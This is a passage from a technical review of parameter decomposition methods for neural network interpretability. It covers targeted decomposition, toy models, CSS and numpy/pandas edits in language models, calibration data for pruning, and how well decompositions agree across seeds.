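and let the target data be the inputs $(s,0)$. The first part is now the subcomponent and the second is $\Delta$. On target data $\Delta$ outputs zero, so the adversary can do nothing with it, whatever $n$ is. On the non-target input $(0,1)$, however, removing the subcomponent is harmless only if $n=0$. With $n=0$ its importance there can be 0, but with $n=7$ it has to be 1, and that adds to the loss. Had only the target data counted towards sparsity, the importance network could have put a 1 on every non-target input free of charge. Nothing would then be removed on those inputs, and $n=7$ would do as well as $n=0$.

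The same loss keeps unrelated mechanisms out of the subcomponents. The 3 in the second row matters only on non-target inputs. A subcomponent for it would be penalized each time the network used it, while $\Delta$ is never penalized, so the 3 stays in $\Delta$. A mechanism that the network uses on both kinds of data still gets a subcomponent, since the target output depends on it. Vigouroux and Sharkey double the weight of the importance loss on non-target batches, because few subcomponents are active there.

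The method discourages side effects only on the kinds of text that the non-target stream contains, so the stream is harder to choose when a model's training text is private. Vigouroux and Sharkey could use the Pile because their language models were trained on it.

### One feature out of five

The toy model that stores five features in two numbers is small enough to show how each choice of data affects the components found in each matrix. In the SPD paper's version, an encoder turns five inputs, of which usually only one is nonzero, into a point in a plane. A two-by-two identity matrix returns the point unchanged, and a decoder turns it back into five numbers. The identity matrix is included only as an example of a rank-two mechanism. We write $h_k$ for the point that represents feature $k$, scaled to length 1.

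When the data contains all five features, the encoder and decoder each split into one subcomponent per feature. The identity matrix splits into two subcomponents, which are both active on every input and mean little individually.

The *naive {2}* run uses the ordinary method with feature 2 as the only input, so in the encoder only the second entry of each read direction $V$ affects the output. The encoder that Vigouroux and Sharkey obtained this way was right for feature 2 and arbitrary for the other four. The run also produced many inactive subcomponents with weights everywhere except at feature 2. These appear because the subcomponents must add up to the original matrix. The active subcomponent has arbitrary entries for the other features, so the inactive ones have to make up the difference without changing the output for feature 2.

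When feature 2 is the only target and the other features are non-target data, one subcomponent per matrix remains. In the encoder and decoder, this subcomponent resembles the one for feature 2 in the full decomposition. In the identity matrix, it maps $h_2$ to itself, so in its simplest form it is $h_2h_2^\top$. The rest of the identity matrix maps $h_2$ to zero and goes into $\Delta$.

*Targeted {1, 2, 3}.* Three features are enough to span the plane, and this run recovers the whole identity matrix. Random ablation rules out using three subcomponents, $h_1h_1^\top$, $h_2h_2^\top$ and $h_3h_3^\top$, even though each input would then need only one of them instead of two. *Making sense of parameter space decomposition* describes a similar trick, with many subcomponents arranged in a circle and only the best-aligned one switched on. The trick fails here because, when feature 1 is active, the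 supposedly inactive subcomponent for feature 2 would add $(h_2^\top h_1)\,h_2$, which for neighbouring corners of a regular pentagon is an error of about 0.31 along $h_2$.

Bushnaq and colleagues expected a decomposition over a subset of the data to recover the subcomponents relevant to that subset. In the encoder and the decoder the targeted method does this, and the naive method doesn't. In the identity matrix neither does, because $h_2h_2^\top$ is a slice cut out by the target data and need not be among the parts of the full decomposition. Five targeted runs, one per feature, would give five different slices of the same matrix. Nor could one add them up to get the matrix back. For a regular pentagon,

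$$\sum_{k=1}^{5}h_kh_k^\top=\tfrac52\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

which is two and a half times too much, because the slices overlap. So even a faithful narrow decomposition can contain parts that exist only relative to its target, at least where a mechanism has a rank above one.

### From toy models to CSS

Vigouroux and Sharkey also tested targeted decomposition on the toy model in which 50 neurons compute 100 functions, one for each input number. They chose inputs 5, 10 and 15 as the target. In the first matrix, where the full decomposition finds 100 subcomponents, the targeted one found exactly the three that process these inputs, and the importance network left them inactive when other inputs were on. Five subcomponent slots were enough, compared with at least 100 for the full decomposition, and training converged in about 500 steps instead of 2,500. Each targeted step runs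 two batches, so computation per subcomponent falls by less than a factor of five, but there are also far fewer subcomponents to train.

The more interesting test uses a larger but still narrow target, CSS, which is the language that sets the colours, sizes and layout of web pages. For the four-layer model, Vigouroux and Sharkey used all the CSS files from one part of the Pile as target data and the Pile in general as non-target data. They first deleted the CSS comments, which programmers write in ordinary English, because leaving them in would have made the model's English mechanisms part of the target.

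This decomposition produced 1,638 subcomponents, compared with 9,972 for the full decomposition of the same model, and used about 7% of the computation. Part of the reduction in computation comes from a shorter run, which processed about 3.3 billion positions across both streams, a quarter as many as the full run. The rest comes from having about a sixth as many slots and a much smaller importance network. On average, 89.6 subcomponents were important at a position, compared with 205 in the full decomposition, and the adversarial KL divergence was 0.45, compared with 0.83. However, the full decomposition's figures are averages over the whole Pile, which is more varied than CSS.

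To test whether the 1,638 subcomponents contain what the model knows about CSS, Vigouroux and Sharkey deleted everything else. On CSS files from a different collection, the reduced model's predictions had a KL divergence of about 0.6 from the original's. On every other language they tried, including Python and English, the divergence was 2 or more. A divergence of 0.6 means that the reduced model gives the tokens favoured by the original about 55% of their former probability, as a geometric average; at a divergence of 2, the figure is under 14%. The reduced model tended to predict "the" over and over on English text, and "count" on Python.

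The loss of English is less impressive than it looks. Deleting $\Delta$ deletes most of the network, and a naive decomposition would very likely fail on English too. Removing CSS mechanisms from the intact model is a harder test, since everything else should keep working. One can't simply remove all 1,638, because many of them also serve other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey therefore made a shortlist of subcomponents that are often active on CSS and rarely on the Pile, and examined it by hand. They describe three:

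- One in the first layer helps to predict the hyphen after a keyword, as in "background-color". It was also active in some HTML and Python files, but only where these contained snippets of CSS.
- One in the last layer helps to predict the unit after a number, such as "px", "em" or "%".
- Another in the last layer handles indentation in CSS but not in Python.

Removing any one of the three subcomponents made predictions on CSS worse and left the other languages practically unchanged. The indentation subcomponent is the most informative example. The spaces at the start of a line look the same in CSS and the other languages, so the subcomponent must depend on something that marks the context as CSS. How the model keeps track of that is not yet known. However, these are three chosen examples out of 1,638, taken from a shortlist already selected for specificity.

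### Erasing and swapping two abbreviations

Python programmers almost always import the libraries numpy and pandas under the short names "np" and "pd". Vigouroux and Sharkey used only the prompts "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" as target data to decompose a 12-block model. The model has 85 million weights outside the vocabulary tables, about three times as many as the four-layer model. Nobody had fully decomposed a model this large. The targeted run took 30,000 steps and found 248 subcomponents.

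They then removed each subcomponent individually from the full model and measured how much the two predictions changed. Every subcomponent affected at least one prompt, with some affecting only the numpy prompt, some only the pandas prompt and some both. They also ran each edited model on more than 100,000 tokens from the Pile, leaving out passages that contain either prompt, and recorded the 99th percentile of the KL divergence to measure the worst side effects. Some of the subcomponents that affect both prompts mattered a good deal on general text, including one kind that is active at the beginning of every line. The subcomponents specific to one prompt mattered almost nowhere else.

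Removing the subcomponents specific to "import numpy as" stopped the model from completing it with "np", and removing those specific to "import pandas as" stopped the model from completing it with "pd". In both cases, the divergence on other text stayed below 0.01.

For the second edit they exchanged the write directions of two subcomponents, so that the model would read "numpy" and write "pd". Let $a$ be the value of $V_{\text{np}}^\top x$ on the numpy prompt and $b$ the value of $V_{\text{pd}}^\top x$ on the pandas prompt. The numpy subcomponent becomes

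$$\frac{b}{a}\,U_{\text{pd}}V_{\text{np}}^\top ,$$

which on the numpy prompt writes $\frac ba U_{\text{pd}}\,a=b\,U_{\text{pd}}$, the same vector that the pandas subcomponent used to write on its own prompt. The pandas subcomponent changes in the same way. They did this for two pairs in the tenth block, one in the attention mechanism, where it copies information from the library's name to the next token, and one in the MLP. The edited model imported numpy as "pd" and pandas as "np", including in the middle of realistic code. On most tokens of the Pile the divergence stayed below 0.1, even at places where the model predicts "np" or "pd" for unrelated reasons.

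The swap is stronger evidence than the erasure, because training covers the effect of weakening or removing subcomponents but never a new combination of a read direction with a write direction. The swap worked anyway, and those two pairs were the only ones Vigouroux and Sharkey tried. They concede that short, memorised sequences are an easy case and that editing general knowledge would take more work. Comparing the edits with ordinary fine-tuning would also have been useful, because in the emoticon experiment the adapters with enough examples beat the manual edit.

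A naive decomposition over the same two prompts reproduced both predictions, but removing any of its subcomponents from the model badly hurt its performance on general text. This is expected if the subcomponents' read directions are arbitrary outside the few directions that the prompts span.

The naive result seems to contradict Christensen and Smith, who used the ordinary method on two sentences and found well-contained effects. This may be partly because they removed something different. In the two-by-two example with $n=7$, subtracting the subcomponent changes the output on $(0,1)$ from $(1,3)$ to $(-13,3)$. Suppressing its directions, as Christensen and Smith did, changes it only to $(-0.26,3)$, because the amount removed can't exceed what the original matrix does along those directions. But suppression also has less effect on the target input $(1,0)$, where it lowers the output only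 from 2 to 1.82, while subtraction lowers it to 0. Since Christensen and Smith's edits to GPT-2 did have large effects on their targets, the read directions of their three subcomponents were probably not as arbitrary as in this example. A hundred simple facts are also a much easier test than the worst one per cent of 100,000 tokens, and Christensen and Smith examined only three subcomponents that looked promising, whereas the naive result covers all of them.

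### Slices, merged parts and lost duplicates

The subcomponents from a targeted run process only the part of activation space that the target data span, as in the identity matrix above. With a target as small as two prompts, they can also merge mechanisms that broader data would separate. Vigouroux and Sharkey found 77 subcomponents when they decomposed the four-layer model over the same two import lines, whereas those lines activate 1,708 subcomponents in the model's full decomposition.

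Some linear algebra shows how far merging could go. The two prompts give each matrix at most five different input vectors, $x_1$ to $x_5$. If none of these is a weighted sum of the others, there are vectors $v_1$ to $v_5$ for which $v_i^\top x_j$ is 1 when $i=j$ and 0 otherwise. The sum

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}(Wx_i)\,v_i^\top$$

then agrees with $W$ on all five inputs. Each input needs only one of the five parts, and any combination of the others can go, along with $\Delta$. So this decomposition passes every ablation test on the target data, but its parts correspond to places in the two prompts. Each part does everything that the matrix does at that place, however many mechanisms are involved. Over 24 matrices it would need at most 120 subcomponents, which is uncomfortably close to 77.

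Only the non-target data count against such a solution, and only to the extent that its parts would matter on general text. The successful edits suggest that this pressure was enough to isolate what is specific to each library in the larger model. It may not have separated the mechanisms that both prompts always use in the same way. To separate those, a researcher would have to add target prompts in which they vary, perhaps import lines for other libraries or other phrases containing "as".

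The other worry is duplicate mechanisms, like the two parallel paths in the earlier example, where one path could have an importance of zero. A full decomposition might still give that path a subcomponent because the path matters on some other input. A targeted decomposition leaves that path in $\Delta$. The adversary doesn't prevent this, since the output is the same whether the adversary keeps or removes $\Delta$.

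Vigouroux and Sharkey looked for lost duplicates by removing each subcomponent twice, once from the full model and once from a bare circuit made only of the active subcomponents. If $\Delta$ holds a duplicate, the full model can compensate for the removal, but the bare circuit can't. In the two-path example at $x=0.8$, suppose the second path has ended up in $\Delta$. Removing the first path leaves the full network's output at 1 but changes the bare circuit's output from 1 to 0. They flagged a subcomponent if removing it raised the KL divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model and by more than 0.2 in the circuit.

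The test works only when the duplicate compensates almost completely and the removal has a measurable effect in the circuit. Without near-complete compensation, both models go wrong in ways that are hard to compare. Most subcomponents fail at least one of the two conditions, so the test gives no information about them.

To check that the test can find duplicates, Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small model that was bound to have some. The model had two attention layers and learned to copy a number from one position to the next. During training, they switched off each layer's contribution with probability 0.4, but never both at once, so the model had to learn the copying twice. A final matrix, which had no duplicate, served as a comparison. The test flagged many of the attention subcomponents, which confirms that the targeted method loses duplicates when a network has them.

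In the 12-block model, the test gave no sign of missing duplicates for the two abbreviations. The erasure independently supports this, because it was done in the full model, with $\Delta$ still present, where an intact duplicate would have kept producing "np". The test did flag some subcomponents of the CSS decomposition, so $\Delta$ probably contains some CSS mechanisms that the 1,638 subcomponents leave out. Removing CSS mechanisms from that model to make it forget the language might therefore leave part of the ability intact.

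## Decomposing over synthetic inputs

Decomposition can use synthetic data instead of human writing. Most of the early experiments used randomly generated inputs because the networks were toy models that did not take text as input. Two other kinds of synthetic input matter for language models: random noise, which some methods assume as the input distribution without sampling from it, and text that the model itself generates.

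### Generators for toy models

In the model that stores five features in two numbers, each input number is zero with probability 0.95 and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The numbers vary independently, so several features can be active at once. Braun and colleagues used similar generators for their other toy models, and the settings determine how often an input mixes features:

| Toy network | Values of an active feature | Probability of being active | Inputs with two or more active features |
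|---|---|---|---|
| Stores 5 features in 2 numbers | 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 2% |
| Stores 40 features in 10 numbers | 0 to 1 | 0.05 | 60% |
| Computes 100 functions with 50 neurons | −1 to 1 | 0.01 | 26% |
| Adds up 4 hand-coded functions | on or off | 0.05 | 1% |

Braun and colleagues decomposed each trained network over the distribution it was trained on. Bushnaq and colleagues did the same with SPD. They used inputs with a single active feature only afterwards, to inspect which subcomponents responded to it. Both methods therefore had to separate features that were often active together, and both succeeded in the 40-feature model.

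A matched generator is the most favourable case, however. Take the encoder of the five-feature model, a matrix with two rows and five columns, and suppose that someone decomposes it over inputs in which each feature is active with probability $q$. A split with one part per feature needs $5q$ parts on an average input. But the matrix has rank two, so two parts are also enough. If one of them writes along the direction for feature 1 and the other along the direction for feature 2, those two features need one part each and the other three need both. The average is then

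$$2\big(1-(1-q)^4\big).$$

At $q=0.05$ the split by feature needs an average of 0.25 parts and the two-part split needs 0.37, so the importance loss favours the split by feature. Above about $q=0.31$ the two-part split needs fewer parts, even though the weights are the same. The toy experiments show that a method can find the features when the generator makes them sparse, but not that it would find them whatever the inputs. In Vigouroux and Sharkey's runs on selected features, the two distributions differed, which is rare in toy experiments.

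Knowing the true features also helps researchers choose settings, score results and group subcomponents. APD needs the average number of parts per input, and Braun and colleagues knew the generator's probabilities when they set it. The usual score for success compares each column of the original matrix with the closest part, which assumes that the columns are the correct parts. In the five-feature model, APD's parts point in almost exactly the right directions by this score (a cosine similarity of 0.998) but are about 11% too short, while SPD's are within 1% of the right length. In the SPD experiments, the researchers grouped the subcomponents into components themselves, and could see the groups because they knew the mechanisms.

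Still, the right decomposition can be unclear even when the inputs are fully known. In the model with 100 functions, APD split the output matrix into about 100 parts, roughly one per feature. On inputs from the same distribution, SPD found the 50 jointly active subcomponents described earlier. Bushnaq and colleagues had thought that either answer could be right, but they now consider APD's split a mistake caused by a poor choice of $k$. SPD also produces something close to one subcomponent per feature if the coefficient of its importance loss is too high, although the importances then fall far below 1 and the reconstruction gets worse. Because the method and its settings can change the parts even when the data stay the same, a study of the data's influence has to hold both fixed.

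Nobody knows the mechanisms of a real network in advance, so Bushnaq and colleagues suggest inserting a known one, such as an identity matrix, into a language model and adjusting the settings until SPD recovers it as a single high-rank component. This gives researchers one known mechanism to check against, as in a toy model, while the decomposition still runs on ordinary text.

Each input in Christensen and Smith's toy model is a sequence of 64 tokens, drawn at random from a vocabulary of 128, except that a special marker appears once at a random place and again at the end. The network has to predict the token that followed the first marker. The other tokens are random, so no other pattern can help. The network needs two steps, which together are called an induction head. In the first attention layer, the position after the first marker receives the information that it follows a marker. In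 the second layer, the final marker attends to that position and copies its token.

SPD recovered this circuit. It found one subcomponent in each of five of the six query, key and value matrices, and 11 in the second layer's value matrix, about five of which were active on an average input. Christensen and Smith think this matrix needs more because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128. If they are right, the number of subcomponents depends on the data generator. If only four tokens could follow the marker, decomposing the same network would require about four subcomponents in this matrix, because it would receive only four different vectors at the relevant position.

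Christensen and Smith also counted the loss only at the last token, both in training and in decomposition. The decomposed network's attention is almost identical to the original's in the second layer, with a KL divergence of 0.002, but the divergence in the first layer is 0.385. This is probably because the first layer's attention matters for the last token at just one position, so the loss doesn't constrain it at the others. Counting the loss on only some outputs can therefore leave weights undetermined, as a narrow choice of inputs can.

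### White noise

Singular value decomposition picks its parts from the weights alone, but its ranking of them is equivalent to an assumption about the inputs. Suppose that $\hat W$ approximates the matrix $W$ with an error $E=W-\hat W$. White noise is random input whose entries have mean zero, variance 1 and no correlation with each other, so the average of $xx^\top$, which the earlier sections called $\Sigma$, is the identity matrix $I$. The earlier formula for the average squared error at the output then reduces to

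$$\operatorname{tr}(E\,\Sigma\,E^\top)=\operatorname{tr}(EE^\top)=\sum_{i,j}E_{ij}^2 .$$

The right-hand side is the ordinary squared error of the weights, so the matrix closest to $W$ in this sense also has the smallest average output error on white noise. For any given number of rank-one parts, singular value decomposition gives the best such approximation by keeping the parts with the largest singular values, which measure the parts' sizes.

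A small matrix shows how far this ranking can be from the truth. Let

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where the two parts have singular values 2 and 1. On white noise, removing the first part causes an average squared error of $2^2\times1=4$, and removing the second causes an error of 1. Now let the first input number have a variance of only 0.1. Removing the first part causes an error of $2^2\times0.1=0.4$, while the second still causes an error of 1. Someone who kept one part on the strength of its singular value would keep the wrong one. The order changes when the first variance falls below 0.25.

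In this example the inputs change only the ranking. If they are correlated, they change the parts as well. Give both input numbers a variance of 1 again, but with a correlation of 0.5. Keeping only the first part now causes an error of 1. The best rank-one approximation is approximately

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.83&0.28\\0.55&0.08\end{pmatrix},$$

with an error of about 0.70. It writes to both outputs, because the first input number now helps to predict the second. In general, one can find the best approximation for known inputs by applying singular value decomposition to $W\Sigma^{1/2}$ and multiplying the result by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. That procedure uses data, but only through $\Sigma$.

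Language model activations are far from white. *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning* (Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras, 2024) mentions very large outlier features as a major obstacle to storing these models with fewer bits. A direction with such an outlier matters far more than you could tell from the weights alone.

The identity also applies to VPD. Its one loss term that doesn't use data, the penalty on the residual component $\Delta$, equals, up to a constant, the error that leaving out $\Delta$ would cause if every matrix received white noise. This hardly matters in practice because the penalty's large coefficient pushes $\Delta$ close to zero, so leaving it out would cause little error under any input distribution. The implicit white noise matters only when a method has to leave something out.

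$\Sigma$ also doesn't show whether the inputs are sparse. For the inputs of the five-feature model, it has 0.0167 on the diagonal and 0.0006 everywhere else, so apart from its scale it is nearly the $\Sigma$ of white noise. Braun and colleagues point out that singular value decomposition can find at most two parts in that model's encoder. Knowing $\Sigma$ would not help it find the five features. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues compare parameter decomposition to a singular value decomposition with more parts than the rank, in which the parts have similar effects on the rest of the network.

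Random noise would make poor decomposition data because it is not sparse. If a linear network receives normally distributed noise, $V^\top x$ is almost never exactly zero, so practically every input needs every part of any exact split. The importance loss then barely distinguishes between splits with the same number of parts. Nonlinear functions restore some sparsity, since a ReLU neuron may be inactive on half of the noise inputs. But the resulting parts would reflect how the network processes noise, which it may never have learned to do in any organised way.

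### Text written by the model

No published work seems to have decomposed a language model over text that the same model wrote. Bushnaq and colleagues came closest when they decomposed a two-layer model over SimpleStories. Another language model wrote those stories, but they were the two-layer model's ordinary training text.

The best available evidence comes from pruning, which makes a model smaller by removing weights. Researchers run the model on a small calibration set, often 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, estimate how important each weight is on those passages, and remove the least important weights. *Preserving LLM Capabilities through Calibration Data Curation* (2025) describes the common objective as reconstructing each layer's output on that set, and *FlexRank* uses the same objective.

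The simplest method, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights without using data. Removing a single weight $w_{ij}$ causes an average squared error of $w_{ij}^2$ times the average of $x_j^2$, so ranking weights by size is correct for white noise. The pruning method Wanda multiplies the size of each weight by the typical size of its input. In the example with the variance of 0.1, it would score the weight of 2 at about 0.63 and the weight of 1 at 1, which is the right order.

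In *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026) removed 60% of the weights from Llama-3.1-8B. Magnitude pruning preserved 9.5% of the original model's scores on average across four groups of tests. Wanda preserved 34.0% when calibrated on C4, a collection of web pages that is the usual choice for calibration. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 14.5% and 47.6%. Magnitude pruning, which is the white-noise ranking, thus did much worse than a ranking based on ordinary text.

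Random tokens are a milder kind of noise, because they pass through the model's own embedding table and produce activations of roughly realistic size. Williams and colleagues compared them with other calibration data on five models, each pruned by half with two methods, and random tokens gave the lowest accuracy in all ten comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B had an average accuracy of 67.8% before pruning. After pruning with SparseGPT, its accuracy was 47.3% with random tokens and 54.8% with C4. Text generated by the model itself gave 53.8%, better than the 50.9% from Cosmopedia, a collection of textbooks and stories written by a different language model. Across the five models, pruning with SparseGPT on self-generated text gave accuracies from 1.0 points below to 2.1 points above those with C4.

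Averages of this kind can hide large differences between abilities. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, SparseGPT preserved the following percentages of Llama-3.1-8B's scores after removing 60% of its weights:

| Calibration data | General | Code | Maths | Average of four groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 60.7 | 0.4 | 14.5 | 40.0 |
| MetaMath, a set of maths problems | 46.2 | 19.9 | 52.2 | 50.0 |
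| The model's own text, written without a prompt | 57.2 | 26.4 | 19.0 | 46.7 |
| The model's own text, prompted for each ability | 56.1 | 47.3 | 39.4 | 57.1 |
| Equal mixture of existing texts for the four abilities | 59.7 | 52.3 | 37.8 | 58.8 |

Results on the fourth group, commonsense questions, range only from 82 to 86, so these questions alone would suggest that the choice of calibration data hardly matters. On code, calibrating with the model's unprompted text works much better than calibrating with C4. One reason may be that models write code unprompted. *Rethinking Pruning Large Language Models* (2024) reports that such text often included programs, even after everything that did not look like English was removed.

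What the text covers seems to matter more than its source. The same model generated the prompted and unprompted text, but the prompted text scores ten points higher on average. Some of the gain comes from filtering the passages by predictability and repetition. When Xu and colleagues kept the division into four abilities but picked passages at random, the average was 49.2. On Qwen2.5-7B, the prompted and filtered text scored higher than the mixture of existing texts, 75.8 to 74.0.

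Who wrote the calibration text may matter more for models trained to reason at length. In *Think Before You Prune*, Wang, Diao and colleagues (2025) removed 40% of Qwen3-8B by deleting whole attention heads and groups of neurons. The original model solves 96.7% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. The pruned model solved 14.4% when calibrated on existing GSM8K solutions and 65.1% when calibrated on the original model's own solutions to such questions. The second version also computed the loss only on the solution tokens, so the change of text may not account for the whole gain. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the fact that such models learn through reinforcement learning on their own output, which makes that output a closer match to what they process in use.

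The gain appeared only with a method that ranks weights by gradients. Methods that reconstruct each layer's output hardly benefited from the model's own solutions. The gradient score for a weight is

$$\Big|\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w}\,w\Big|,$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the loss on the calibration text. This is close to APD's attribution, which also multiplies gradients by weights, though APD uses gradients of the outputs. VPD tests removals instead, but it too judges them by their effect on the model's final predictions. Its results may therefore be sensitive to the text in the way that the gradient method is.

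These pruning results are relevant to parameter decomposition because both techniques estimate the importance of weights on chosen inputs. If the weights for programming score as unimportant when SparseGPT uses C4, a decomposition over C4 could also leave the programming mechanisms without their own subcomponents. The pruning results suggest that this effect could be substantial.

These numbers probably overstate the risk, however. A calibration set of 128 passages has about 262,000 tokens, whereas VPD's main run used 13 billion, some 50,000 times as many. An ability that the small sample misses by chance would be exercised many times in the larger one. Pruning also has to delete a fixed share of the weights, so keeping those that support one ability can mean deleting those that support another. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the mixture's advantage over C4 was only 4.6 points when they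 removed 30% of the weights, compared with 18.8 points at 60%. Decomposition deletes no weights and can count different subcomponents as important on different inputs, so maths need not displace general knowledge.

Good pruning results also would not establish that a text is good for decomposition. Pruning succeeds if the remaining weights give accurate answers, even if each weight serves a dozen unrelated mechanisms. If two mechanisms always occur together in the calibration set, pruning can still succeed by keeping both, but a decomposition may merge them. The prompted text could cause such merging, because a model asked for 32 grade-school maths problems may write 32 similar ones. Xu and colleagues selected passages to limit repeated phrases, which helps with variety but does not ensure that mechanisms occur separately.

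For models whose training text is private, the model's own text is still an attractive substitute. A model that has learned to predict its training text well should produce similar text when it writes freely, including conversations like those it saw in later training. However, researchers often make a model favour its most likely tokens, which improves the prose but removes unusual continuations, including some of the inputs that need rare mechanisms. Williams and colleagues forced the first word to be English for three of their models, because these would otherwise have written in other languages as well. This was reasonable for English tests, but in a decomposition it would make the mechanisms for those other languages rare or absent.

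A model also has to read text it would rarely write, such as misspelled questions or badly scanned documents. A mechanism for interpreting such text would seldom matter on the model's own output, however much of it there was. Real prompts paired with the model's own answers, as in Wang and colleagues' experiment, would cover more of these cases, as long as the decomposition also counts the prompt positions.

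## Comparing decompositions made from different data

Two decompositions of the same network differ even when only the random starting values change. So if a decomposition over CSS files differs from one over general text, the data account for only the part of the difference beyond what two runs on the same text would show. Measuring either difference requires a way to tell whether a subcomponent from one run has a counterpart in another.

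### Matching subcomponents

The numbering of subcomponents is arbitrary, so number 12 in one run may correspond to number 480 in the next. Vigouroux and Sharkey treat each matrix $UV^\top$ as one long vector and look for the subcomponent in the other run with the highest cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For rank-one matrices it is a product:

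$$\cos\big(UV^\top,\,U'V'^\top\big)=\cos(U,U')\,\cos(V,V').$$

If both directions have a similarity of 0.7, the matrices have a similarity of only 0.49. The mean max cosine similarity is the average of each subcomponent's best score.

A best-match score overstates similarity because it is the largest of many scores. Two random vectors with 768 entries typically have a similarity of about 0.03 in absolute value, but the best of several hundred candidates scores much higher. Bushnaq and colleagues report an average of 0.13 for both $U$ and $V$ when the subcomponents still have their random starting values, and 0.012 for the whole matrices. Vigouroux and Sharkey get their baseline by replacing the second run with an untrained copy. The baseline rises with the number of candidates, so comparing runs of different sizes requires a baseline with the same numbers of subcomponents, and matching in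 both directions.

Matching each subcomponent to its most similar counterpart can also hide merging. Suppose one run has separate subcomponents $U_AV^\top$ and $U_BV^\top$, where $U_A$ and $U_B$ are orthogonal and equally long, and another run has the merged subcomponent $(U_A+U_B)V^\top$. Each separate subcomponent has a similarity of 0.71 to the merged one, so both would pass a threshold of 0.7. One-to-one matching would instead leave one of them without a partner.

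Most experience with such scores comes from sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations into features. Each feature has an encoder direction that detects it and a decoder direction that writes it back, roughly corresponding to $V$ and $U$ respectively. Under the strictest measure in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026), two features match only if one-to-one matching pairs them both by encoder and by decoder, with both similarities above 0.7. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends also reporting how many matched pairs have the same effect on the output. For subcomponents, one could remove each member of a pair separately from the original network and compare the resulting predictions on the same texts.

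### Agreement between runs on the same data

In the toy models that store features in fewer numbers, SPD recovers the known directions with an average similarity of 1.000, whatever the seed (the number that starts the random number generator). Language models are different. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their VPD decomposition over the Pile with five seeds:

| What they compared | Similarity between seeds | At random starting values |
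|---|---|---|
| Write directions $U$ | 0.481 | 0.126 |
| Read directions $V$ | 0.516 | 0.130 |
| Whole subcomponents $UV^\top$ | 0.283 | 0.012 |
| Components, after grouping | 0.318 | not reported |

The agreement is well above chance but far from complete. These figures are the baseline for any comparison between datasets. A similarity of 0.28 for whole subcomponents between a Pile decomposition and a decomposition over Python files would therefore not be evidence that the data had an effect.

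Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much these numbers matter. Networks may learn well partly because many different settings of the weights solve the same problem, and the researchers think a network may likewise have a space of equally good decompositions. They would like runs with different seeds to give similar decompositions, but they care more that the parts are faithful to the network's computation.

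A comparison with transcoders, which imitate a layer's output with sparse features, suggests that the loss is also partly responsible for low agreement between seeds. Transcoders trained to reproduce each layer's output had a similarity of 0.81 between seeds. When transcoders were trained instead on the model's final predictions, as VPD is, the similarity fell to 0.44. The network and the text were the same in both cases, but a loss on the final predictions leaves more room for different solutions. Low agreement therefore does not by itself show that a network lacks definite parts.

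The seed figures also affect another of their results. They counted how often a subcomponent from the run with half the standard number had more than one match with similarity above 0.5 in the run with four times the standard number, comparing only $U$. Only 2.7% did, compared with 57% in a similar test on transcoders, which they take as evidence that VPD does not split features as its capacity grows. But runs of the same size have an average similarity of only 0.48 for $U$, so many subcomponents may not have even one match above 0.5, let alone two.

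### Two prompts, together and apart

Vigouroux and Sharkey ran their targeted method twice on "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" in the four-layer model, changing only the seed. The read directions of matched subcomponents were highly similar. The write directions mostly agreed too, but less closely in the query and key matrices, which determine which tokens the model attends to.

They then decomposed the model over each prompt separately. If the method finds definite parts, the subcomponents for both prompts together should be the union of those for each. Of the 77 subcomponents in the joint run, 69 had a strong match in at least one of the single-prompt runs:

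| Where the joint run's subcomponents have a match | Number |
|---|---|
| Only in the numpy run | 18 |
| Only in the pandas run | 19 |
| In both runs | 32 |
| In neither run | 8 |

Ninety per cent is a good result, but the change of data was small. Each single prompt was half of the joint target, and all the runs used the Pile as general text. The percentage also covers only subcomponents from the joint run, so a subcomponent found only in a single-prompt run would not lower it.

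In the unwanted solution described earlier, each part stands for one position in the prompts and does everything the matrix does there. Such parts could also pass the nested test. But most matrices receive five distinct inputs from the two prompts, and only the one at "import" is common to both, because the activations at "as" depend on the library's name before it. If each part stood for one position, only about a fifth of the parts would belong to both prompts. The actual share is 32 of 69, which is evidence against the extreme version of this solution.

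Good agreement between seeds does not mean that the parts are independent of the data. In the toy model with the identity matrix, every seed should find the same slice for feature 2, yet a different target gives a different slice. A short calculation suggests that something similar could happen in a language model. Suppose that a subcomponent has to satisfy $V^\top x_1=1$ on one target input $x_1$, and that the average of $(V^\top x)^2$ on general text should be as small as possible. If $\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ on that text and has an inverse, the best read direction is

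$$V=\frac{\Sigma^{-1}x_1}{x_1^\top\Sigma^{-1}x_1}.$$

Every seed would find the same $V$, but that $V$ would depend only on the activations for the two kinds of data, not on the matrix being decomposed. Real training has more constraints, but the same effect could partly explain the strong agreement in $V$.

### 77 subcomponents against 1,708

The joint run on narrow data has 77 subcomponents, while the same prompts activate 1,708 in the full decomposition, 22 times as many. This is the most direct comparison of narrow with full data, and Vigouroux and Sharkey cite it as a visible example of merging.

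Merging probably explains much of the gap, but the runs also differed in other ways. The targeted run had enough slots, leaving 96% of its 1,920 unused, but it had no frequency loss, which would have favoured splitting merged subcomponents. Its exponent in the importance loss ended at 1, compared with 0.4 in VPD, and its importance network was much smaller. It also used adversarial ablation only for the last fifth of training, and adversarial ablation can change such counts greatly, as it did for the sentence about the princess.

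The full decomposition may also use more subcomponents than these prompts need. It uses 1,708 across five distinct positions, an average of at least 342 per position, whereas a position in the Pile needs 205 on average. The difference may be because the importance network is less accurate on very short texts, or because the model uses more of its mechanisms near the start of a text.

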